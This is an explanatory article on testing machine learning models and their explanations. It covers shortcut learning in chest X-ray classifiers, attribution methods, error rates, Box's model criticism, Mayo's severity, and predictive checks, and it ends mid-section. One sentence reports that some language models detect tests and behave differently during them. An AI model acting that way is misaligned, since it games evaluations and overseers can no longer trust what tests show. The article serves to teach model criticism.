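# Critique-oriented testing of machine learning models and their explanations

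## Models, explanations and the errors a test can make

Critique-oriented testing is the search for faults in a machine learning model or in an explanation of one. Many of its tools come from interpretability, the research into what models have learned, but it produces a list of faults instead of an account of how the model works. A typical result might be that a classifier is unreliable for a particular group of patients, or that a heatmap looks equally convincing whether or not the network it explains has learned anything.

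A model is a program whose behaviour developers have fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Examples include image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots. The developers start with a network that has many adjustable numbers, run examples with known answers through it, and adjust the numbers until the outputs are close to the answers. The developers don't specify which aspects of an example the network should use. An explanation is an account of why a model gives an output or how it works inside, and it can come from a method, a person or the model itself. Criticism means both the search for evidence that a model or an explanation is wrong and the flaws found in that search.

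### What a good score can hide

Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data. They divide their examples into three parts, fit the model on one, choose settings with another, and keep the last for a final test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but does little to detect one that has learned the wrong thing, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the rest and share their peculiarities.

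*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the effect can be. The team trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, which the team trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians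 place in the corner of the picture, though most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the imbalance. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but the held-out score rose as the network became less useful elsewhere.

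The token is an example of a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for it, including shortcuts, confounders and "Clever Hans behavior". *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example, a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no bearing on the age of the bones, but if it correlates with one age group in the training data, a classifier can score well by using the tag instead of the bones.

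Testing at another hospital would catch the tag, but not every shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network that detects drains may do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The gap was only 0.028 for MedCLIP, the medical image-and-text model they studied, but its confidence on images with and without drains diverged in the later layers, which they take as a sign of a shortcut. This evidence is suggestive at best, since three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain although the label said there was none.

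Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical outputs on a test set but compute them in quite different ways. They add that, for language models, test questions end up in the training text, and some models can detect a test and behave differently during it.

### The explanations that come under test

Researchers have built methods meant to show what a model relies on, since a test score does not. The oldest family in common use is feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. For images, researchers draw these numbers as a heatmap, or saliency map.

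*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random words from a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to these results, counting the variants closest to the original most heavily, and uses the sum's weights as scores for the words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. The words with high scores included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

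SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order. With $F$ the set of all features and $f(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

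$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Attribution methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Its output rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3). SHAP averages over the orders in which the two numbers can be changed, and gives each half of the credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, raises both numbers together along a straight line. The first number is smaller all the way, so it gets all the credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

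Concept scores explain a network's output in terms of concepts people have words for, instead of pixels. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents one such method, TCAV. An analyst collects pictures of striped things, for example, and a set of random pictures, then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. The score for stripes is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small push in that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

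A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that property, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the approach, because probes can recover a property even from a model trained on data in which that property was of no use.

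A researcher using a probe must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, which people or language models then try to name. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), for example, uses a sparse autoencoder for chest X-rays with 12,288 features, 64 of them active at a time. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated collapsed lungs from other cases and had a language model judge which looked spurious. As Barez and colleagues warn, a feature can have a clear name and still have no effect on the model's output.

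Explaining a behaviour with a circuit is more ambitious, because it means claiming that a particular set of components, connected in a particular way, produces that behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off, or by replacing their activity with activity from another input, and watching the output. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word), and a circuit may capture only part of the computation.

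Language models also produce explanations, as reasoning written before or after an answer. Because these explanations are the easiest to read, they are also the easiest to over-trust. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it sounds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites several experiments in which written reasoning was often unfaithful. The reason it gives, that many plausible stories fit the same behaviour, applies well beyond language models.

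### Counting a test's mistakes

A test that looks for flaws can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a flaw or report one that is not there. The *detection rate* is the share of real flaws that the test finds. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that it reports as flawed. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. Medical researchers call the detection rate *sensitivity* and call precision the *positive predictive value*. They also report *specificity*, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

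Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 10 of which are flawed. A critic, which might be a person or another model, finds 9 of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The critic flags 9 of the 10 flawed outputs, a detection rate of 90%, and 18 of the 90 outputs without flaws, a false alarm rate of 20%. Even with these rates, only 9 of its 27 flags are correct, a precision of 33%, so anyone who acts on a flag without checking will be wrong two times in three. The critic is still useful to someone who does check, because one in three flagged outputs is flawed, compared with one in ten of all outputs.

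Precision depends on how common flaws are, and the other two rates need not. If $D$ is the detection rate, $A$ the false alarm rate and $p$ the share of cases that are flawed, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{D\,p}{D\,p+A\,(1-p)}.$$

If 50 of 100 outputs are flawed, the same critic's precision is 82%. If only one in 100 is flawed, its precision is about 4%. The pneumonia network's precision on real patients also depended on how common the disease was. When Zech and colleagues set its threshold to detect 95% of cases at each hospital, its precision was 49% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH. The false alarm rate was also higher at NIH (77% against 55%), but most of the difference in precision comes from the rarity of the disease there.

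A test usually produces a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms, and a test that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. A threshold that suits one place may not suit another. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one classifier still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs, with an AUC above 0.82, but its detection rate at the NIH threshold fell from 42% to under 1%. Across all findings, 34% to 53% of flags were correct, depending on the classifier and the site.

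### A flawed model or a flawed explanation

If a heatmap of the earlier hand X-ray highlights the hospital's tag, the classifier may be relying on the tag, in which case the model is bad and the explanation is good. Or the classifier may be relying on the bone, while the attribution method highlights sharp edges and bright lettering whatever the network computes. The heatmap looks the same in both cases. A heatmap centred on the bone is also inconclusive, because the method may have missed the classifier's use of the tag.

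Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical check on attributions that would distinguish a model's errors from those of the attribution method. One common check is to scramble the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the output drops, but it may drop only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. Another is to measure how much of the heatmap falls on the object. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network. They turned to mathematical requirements instead.

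In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) want explanations to be used more for questioning models than for justifying them. They make a related objection to scoring heatmaps against an expert's outline of a tumour. If the heatmap and the outline do not match, the model may be at fault, in which case the explanation method should not be marked down for revealing it.

The X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues contains both puzzles. They used Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a late layer of the network. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 58% of findings with one classifier and 38% with the other. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it inside the outline for 89%. There is some reason to blame Grad-CAM for the weaker classifier's result, because LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other, but hardly at all with Grad-CAM, about how concentrated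 that classifier's attributions were on the chest. This is not proof, since LIME and SHAP could share a fault.

They also tested whether a heatmap concentrated on the chest (the whole region of the lungs and heart, not the site of the particular finding) indicated that the classifier's flag was correct. At NIH, this concentration distinguished correct flags from incorrect ones no better than chance for one classifier (AUC 0.484) and barely better for the other (0.524), while the distance of the classifier's score from its threshold did so moderately well (0.646 and 0.660). This does not show that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because a network can base its answer on the lungs and heart and still misjudge what is there.

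To tell the two kinds of flaw apart, a tester needs some independent hold on one side. If the tester already knows what a network has or has not learned, a wrong account of it must be the explanation's fault. If the tester removes the tag and the classifier's answer changes, the classifier was using the tag, whatever the heatmap showed. Evidence counts for most when it comes from a severe test, one that a claim would probably have failed if the claim were false. The main kinds are:

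- statistical misfit, where a model's predictions depart from the data by more than chance allows
- counterexamples, which are particular inputs on which a model fails
- comparison with untrained networks, about which there is nothing learned to explain
- interventions, which change an input or a network and compare the result with what an explanation predicts
- planted flaws, where the tester knows the right answer because the tester put the defect there
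- proofs, and repeated analyses of the same model, which set limits on what an explanation can establish
- critiques written by language models
- experiments on whether criticism helps people judge better
- experience with models in actual use

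## How criticising a model differs from explaining it

Statisticians were separating the search for a model's faults from the use of the model long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. George Box drew this distinction for the small models that scientists fit to experimental data. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, describes an investigator who proposes a tentative model, analyses the data as if the model were right, and then "quickly switches his attitude from that of sponsor to that of critic". The critic examines the residuals, which are the differences between the data and the model's predictions. A pattern in the residuals suggests a better model, and the cycle starts again. Box did not ask whether a model was true, because no simple model is exactly true. The gas law $PV=RT$, for example, is not exact for any real gas but is still useful.

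### Estimation and criticism

Box gave the two roles a mathematical form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Let $A$ stand for all of a model's assumptions, $\theta$ for the quantities the investigator wants to know, and $y$ for the data. The model then splits into two factors:

$$p(y,\theta\mid A)=p(\theta\mid y,A)\;p(y\mid A).$$

The factor $p(\theta\mid y,A)$ gives the plausibility of each value of $\theta$ given the data $y$ and the assumptions $A$, and Box calls its use estimation. Estimation assumes $A$, so it cannot show that $A$ is wrong. Criticism needs the factor $p(y\mid A)$, which gives the probability of such data if the assumptions hold.

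Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, uses an example with ten trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The investigator expects a success rate of about 20%, as firmly as if that figure came from 20 earlier trials. If three of the ten succeed, which had a probability of 0.17 under these assumptions, the estimated success rate moves from 0.20 to 0.23. If eight succeed, it moves to 0.40, and the estimate alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. But under the same assumptions, eight or more successes had a probability of only about 0.0013, so something is probably wrong with the assumptions. Perhaps the trials influenced one another, or the 20% came from a different process.

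Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend estimating only after criticism has failed to find a fault in the model. They rework a textbook problem about ten measurements whose author had gone straight to estimation. The measurements' average and spread agreed well enough with the prior expectations. However, the textbook gave only these two summaries, which were enough for estimation but not for checking the individual measurements for suspicious patterns.

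Explaining a neural network, like estimation, takes the model as given. SHAP divides the network's output among the features, and the shares add up whether the network is good or bad. The parallel is imperfect because Box's models come with explicit assumptions that a critic can check one by one, whereas a critic of a neural network must often first decide what would count as a fault.

Box also knew that criticism can miss faults. Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that make its residuals look as much like random noise as possible, which tends to hide the model's faults. He advised investigators to guard in advance against faults that are likely, dangerous and hard to detect. Critics can also see faults that aren't there, since people find patterns in almost any data. A suspected fault therefore needs a formal test, which Box based on the probability of the data under the model.

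### How much a reassuring result is worth

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes this concern a general rule about evidence. In slides for a seminar, Mayo (2024) writes that we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". The words "just if it is" matter because a test that fails every claim is no use either. She uses "severity" for the probability that a test would find the flaw.

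Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose a method produces a reassuring explanation, such as a heatmap centred on the lungs, for 95% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones. Bayes' rule for updating odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{flawed})},$$

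where "pass" means that the explanation looks reassuring. Reassurance multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who started at 50% should move to 51%. Now take a test that 95% of sound models pass, but only 10% of flawed ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, and the same person should move from 50% to 90%. Sound models do equally well in both cases. The whole difference comes from the flawed models, so a collection of convincing explanations of good models says very little about a method's value as a test.

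A bad-looking explanation is more informative than a reassuring one. In the same example, 5% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones produce an alarming heatmap, so seeing one halves the odds that the model is sound. The method can therefore help a critic somewhat, even though it provides almost no reassurance.

Mayo would not use odds here. The factor in the formula is a likelihood ratio, and she objects that such ratios ignore a procedure's error rates (Mayo, 2025). Her standard case is a researcher who runs a significance test after 10 observations, then after 20, then 30, and stops at the first significant result. If the researcher keeps going long enough, she will find one even if there is no effect. This stopping rule affects the error rate but not the likelihood ratio for the data she ends up with. Defenders of likelihood ratios reply that the data mean the same thing whatever she had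 planned. The dispute makes little difference for the two invented tests, because the pass rates in the formula are themselves error rates.

Both camps should object to a developer who runs the stricter test ten times and reports only a pass. If the runs are independent, a flawed model has a 65% chance of passing at least once. A reported pass then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by about 1.5 instead of 9.5.

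In a talk, *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), Mayo calls a similar abuse "explanation hacking". Her example comes from *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023). Anyone who searches through enough characteristics of a rejected applicant will find one that correlates with rejection, even if the model decided by race or at random. The choice of explanation method offers similar freedom. Jessica Hullman (2023) reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg pointed out that a lender has little motive to reveal why it refused a loan. Different attribution methods give very different explanations of the same refusal, so the lender can pick one that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. If the lender can always find a reassuring explanation, finding one is no evidence that the refusal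 was justified.

Critics can cheat in the same way. Mayo describes work by Meding and Hagendorff (2024) on "fairness hacking", in which an auditor tries one sensitive attribute or fairness measure after another until a difference appears or disappears as desired. One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

She does not object to searching itself. Police who search a DNA database for the source of a sample know that the sample came from somebody, and can reliably recognise the match. A hospital searching for the reason its classifier missed a patient is in a similar position if it can reliably confirm the cause. If the hospital instead compares a thousand groups of patients hoping to find a weakness, some groups will look bad by chance.

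### RED and BLUE explanations

Explanations can help people criticise a model or defend it, and Biecek and Samek think researchers have concentrated too much on defence. They divide the field into two cultures named after the teams in computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team protects it. The colours are also rough acronyms, with RED standing for research, explore and debug, and BLUE for responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics.

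| | RED explanations | BLUE explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Study data, explore models, find and fix faults | Support responsible use, legal duties, trust and ethics |
| When people use them | Mostly while developers are training the model | Mostly when the finished model makes predictions |
| Audience | Developers, researchers and expert users | Lay users, customers and patients |
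| Desired qualities | Faithful to the model and data, and useful for action | Simple and easy to understand |

One example is a hypothetical model that predicts the risk of dying from COVID-19 and helps decide who gets a vaccine first. A BLUE explanation helps a patient or doctor understand the model's assessment and trust it. A RED explanation might help a researcher learn something about a new disease from the model, or help a developer find a mistake to correct.

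Biecek and Samek blame the neglect of RED work partly on five fallacies. One is that models are either interpretable or black boxes, when even a linear formula becomes hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters. Another is that a single best explanation method exists, although different methods answer slightly different questions. A third is that every prediction has one true explanation, which leads people to score heatmaps against a doctor's outline of a tumour. The last two are that a user study is the ultimate validation of any method and that explanations exist to increase users' trust. Reviewers who insist on user studies can hold back a debugging tool that no end user will see. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits the people it is for.

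The colours describe an explanation's purpose, not its quality. Both cultures use SHAP, and Biecek and Samek suggest calling methods like it "purple". A developer looking for bugs can see meaning in an empty pattern as easily as a patient can. Biecek and Samek want benchmarks for debugging, but their list of desired qualities doesn't include a known error rate. By Mayo's standard, a RED explanation is a test only if it would probably have looked different if the model had been sound.

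### Evidence for and against a decision

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) applies the idea of criticism to the moment when a person uses a model's output. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster. He argues that most software that explains its recommendations behaves like Bluster. Even an explanation of why the model chose A instead of B gives only the case for A and against B.

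Miller calls his alternative *evaluative AI*. His example is a tool that helps a doctor decide which of seven conditions a skin lesion is. The tool sets aside the unlikely ones, leaving melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor can examine the other two in the same way before deciding.

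Miller bases part of his argument on how experts reason. He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, much like Box's investigator switching from sponsor to critic.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that leave time to think, but accepts that a single recommendation may work better for decisions made at scale. He also warns that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. Only trials with people can show whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

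Evaluative AI helps the doctor question a diagnosis rather than the model, so somebody still has to test the model. The evidence it gives the doctor comes from that model, which may be flawed. If a classifier has learned to associate a ruler in the photograph with melanoma, its evidence for and against each condition may contain the same error.

### Simpler models or clinical trials

Other researchers would rather do without explanations of black boxes, at least when the stakes are high. Mayo's *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) compares their proposals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can interpret directly. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. She believes such a model usually exists,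 and that companies selling black boxes should be accountable when it does.

An advantage of Rudin's proposal is that an interpretable model needs no second program to explain it, so nobody has to work out which of the two is at fault. However, Biecek and Samek warn that calling a model transparent creates an illusion that it is correct and free of bias. They also think Rudin's criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can disguise a bad model, but not to RED ones, which developers can use to expose it.

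Mayo replies that people can understand a model that nobody has tested. She recalls a model from Duke University that predicted which chemotherapy would suit a cancer patient. Doctors were using it before anyone had validated it properly, and its developers had left out data that did not fit. Mayo doesn't count it as a black box in the machine learning sense, but she adds that its coding errors took years to sort out. The example is therefore not ideal, because the model was not easy to understand.

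She gives a better example in her discussion with readers below the essay. When the pandemic prevented England's school-leaving exams, officials set marks using an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. It raised marks at private schools and lowered them for pupils from less advantaged areas. Pupils knew that their school's past results had affected their marks, and they objected to this.

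Babic and colleagues (2021), writing in *Science*, would rely on trials instead. They call explanations of black boxes "fool's gold", because the reasons given may not be the ones behind the prediction. They would use a reliable black box as it is when the stakes are modest, and ask for well-designed clinical trials of riskier medical devices. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also favour trials, along with validation in as many populations as possible. They point out that scientists still disagree about how paracetamol works, but know from randomised trials that it is safe and effective.

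A randomised trial is a severe test of the claim that patients do better when doctors use the model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the patients whose doctors used the model did better only because they were healthier to begin with. But an average benefit does not show which patients the model fails or why, and a retrained model may need another trial. Results can also change from one hospital to another, which is a good reason to test models in varied populations, as Ghassemi and colleagues ask.

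*Beyond Explainability* (2025) makes a similar case for validation and cites European, American and Chinese rules that require it. But its claim that validation "inherently ensures safety" goes too far, because the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained passed an ordinary validation and still did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

Mayo supports trials where they are feasible, but sees no need to choose between them and explanations. She suggests that instead of building a simple model to mimic the black box, researchers could develop techniques for probing both. They would test the black box's assumptions, such as that future cases will resemble past ones, and help people contest its decisions. She proposes calling this "probative AI".

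Suppose a student receives an explanation that the model would have classified her as ready for graduate school if her test score had been higher. That may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model requires a lower score from students at another college. If the explanation method could never have exposed such a bias, the fact that it reported none isn't evidence that the model is fair. Mayo, who describes herself as an outsider to the field, presents this standard as an aim but doesn't give a procedure for meeting it.

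### When an explanation can serve as a test

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that looking inside a model can be a way of evaluating it, but only if the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or vary the inputs, and predictive if they can use it to predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

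The main example is a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for doctor must be masculine or feminine. The system chooses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron that causes the choice. They then need to determine whether the system assumes that doctors are men. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Repeating the analysis on similar sentences supports both explanations equally. Testing a sentence about a woman doctor distinguishes them, because the neuron should respond only if it responds to doctors rather than men.

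Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their conditions: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention heatmaps and concept bottleneck models. Attention heatmaps show how strongly a language model weights each word. Concept bottleneck models must first identify concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts.

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
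| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention heatmaps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These marks are judgements based on earlier studies, not measurements, and another reader might change a "maybe". In one case that supports the low mark for sparse autoencoders, a feature that seemed to represent a language model's refusal to answer, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Concept bottleneck models do better because experts can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, as it did in a study of arthritis in knee X-rays. But experts have to supply the concepts, which often don't transfer to another task.

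An explanation can be useful to a critic without meeting all three conditions. It can also raise the suspicion, especially when the tester has no idea what to look for. LIME's high score for the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier only explained individual predictions. The criticism began when the researchers checked the word against the training data. A further step would be to remove the message headers and measure how far the accuracy falls.

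Looking inside a model can also show that it lacks a suspected flaw. Lee and colleagues recall a popular task in which a language model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers discovered that models could often get the answer from one of the sentences alone, which suggested that models given both were using the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) then showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use it, so the flaw in the data did not prove a flaw in every model trained on it.

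A critic who suspects a flaw in a model needs to test that suspicion on new cases, however it arose. If a developer notices that the heatmaps for twenty misdiagnosed patients all highlight the corner of the X-ray, those patients cannot confirm that the corner caused the mistakes. The developer got the idea from them, so they would fit it even if it were wrong.

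## Statistical tests of where a model fails to fit its data

Box criticised a model by asking how probable the data were if its assumptions held. Statisticians now usually answer this by simulation. They fit the model, generate many artificial data sets from it, and look for ways the real data stand out. This works for almost any model that can generate data, but the statistician has to choose what to compare, and a poor choice can hide a large misfit.

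### Predictive checks

In a predictive check, a critic chooses a statistic, a number that can be calculated from any data set, such as its largest value. The critic then simulates many data sets from the model, each the same size as the real one, and calculates the statistic for each. If the real value is higher or lower than nearly all the simulated values, the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

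Suppose a hospital records 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 11 emergency admissions on ten nights. The mean is 4 and the variance is 12. An analyst fits a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that happen independently at a constant rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the analyst can test the fit by dividing the variance by the mean, which gives 3 for these counts. In sets of ten counts simulated from the fitted model, this ratio averages about 1 and reaches 3 only once or twice in a thousand sets. The real counts are too variable for the model. The rate may be higher at weekends, or one accident may send in several patients at once, but the check doesn't distinguish between these causes.

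If the analyst had used the mean as the statistic, the check would have found no misfit. Because the analyst fitted the model to these counts, the simulated means would scatter around 4, with the real mean in the middle.

The simulations need values for the model's parameters $\theta$, such as the admission rate. Box drew them from the prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data, so his method is a *prior predictive check*. The *posterior predictive check* is now more common, and draws them from the posterior, the distribution of plausible values after fitting. The simulated data $y^{\text{rep}}$ then have the distribution

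$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta,$$

and for a statistic $T$ the posterior predictive p-value is

$$p_{\text{post}}=P\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y)\mid y\bigr).$$

In practice, the p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as that of the real data. A value near 0 or near 1 suggests a misfit. For the admissions data, it is between 0.001 and 0.002.

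Prior and posterior checks test different claims. If the analyst had been sure beforehand that the rate was about one admission a night, the data could fail a prior check because of that belief, even if the Poisson assumption were right. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (Lloyd and Ghahramani, 2015) recommends posterior checks for very flexible models. Some neural network could have produced almost any data, so a critic can hardly ever refute the claim that one did. It is easier to test, and more useful to know, whether a particular trained network could have produced them.

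### The trouble with using the data twice

A p-value is *calibrated* if, when the model is correct, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A critic who rejects models with p-values below 0.05 then has a false alarm rate of 5%. Posterior predictive p-values aren't calibrated, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Fitting makes the simulated data more like the real data, so the p-values bunch around 0.5. As a result, false alarms are rare, but the critic is also more likely to miss a bad model.

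*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an extreme case. An analyst assumes a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean, and uses the mean as the test statistic. The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. As the data accumulate, the p-value settles at 0.5, just as it would if the data were normal. The p-value only measures how close the fitted mean is to the average of the data, and the two are always close.

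Other statisticians had proposed rescaling the p-values so that they are uniform when the model is correct. Moran and colleagues show that this doesn't help here, because the rescaled p-values are uniform for Cauchy data too. A critic with a threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects the wrong model 5% of the time, as often as the correct one.

Their own remedy is the *holdout predictive check*. The analyst splits the data into $y^{\text{obs}}$ and $y^{\text{new}}$, fits the model to the first part, and compares the simulations with the second:

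$$p_{\text{hold}}=P\bigl(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y^{\text{new}})\mid y^{\text{obs}},y^{\text{new}}\bigr).$$

The holdout p-value is provably calibrated for statistics that are roughly normal in large samples. It also detects overfitting. In one experiment, a regression model had 100 coefficients to estimate from 50 observations. With a prior too loose to constrain the coefficients, the model fitted the noise, and the holdout p-values fell to almost 0 while the posterior p-values stayed near 0.5. A model of the topics in *New York Times* articles gave a similar result.

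Li and Huggins (2022) independently arrived at the same check in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. They also found that an early version of Moran and colleagues' method was not calibrated. Moran and colleagues then proved this and replaced that version with the simple split.

Splitting the data doesn't make every statistic a good one. Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model to counts whose variance was about 200 times their mean. With the mean as the statistic, the posterior check had a detection rate near zero. The split check detected the misfit about 90% of the time, and more data did not improve this. The model can match the average count, so the only sign of trouble is that the average of the held-out counts tends to land further from the fitted one than it should. For a two-sided test at the 5% level in large samples, their theory gives

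$$\text{detection rate}\approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.96}{\rho}\right),\qquad \rho^2=\frac{\text{variance of the real counts}}{\text{variance under the fitted model}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For counts like the hospital's, with a variance three times the mean, the detection rate is only 26%, however many nights the hospital records. If the real counts vary less than a Poisson model allows, it is below 5%.

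Li and Huggins therefore propose a *divided* check for large data sets. The analyst cuts the data into many blocks, runs a split check on each, and tests whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, this detects even misfits that a single split check misses. In their Poisson experiment, however, the choice of statistic mattered more than the choice of check. With the average squared count in place of the mean, even the ordinary posterior check detected the misfit almost every time in large samples.

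Splitting the data also leaves less of it for fitting the model, makes the result depend somewhat on how the data are split, and rules out statistics that need all the observations together. It does not expose a spurious signal that both parts share, such as the hospital in the pneumonia study.

### Finding where the model and the data differ

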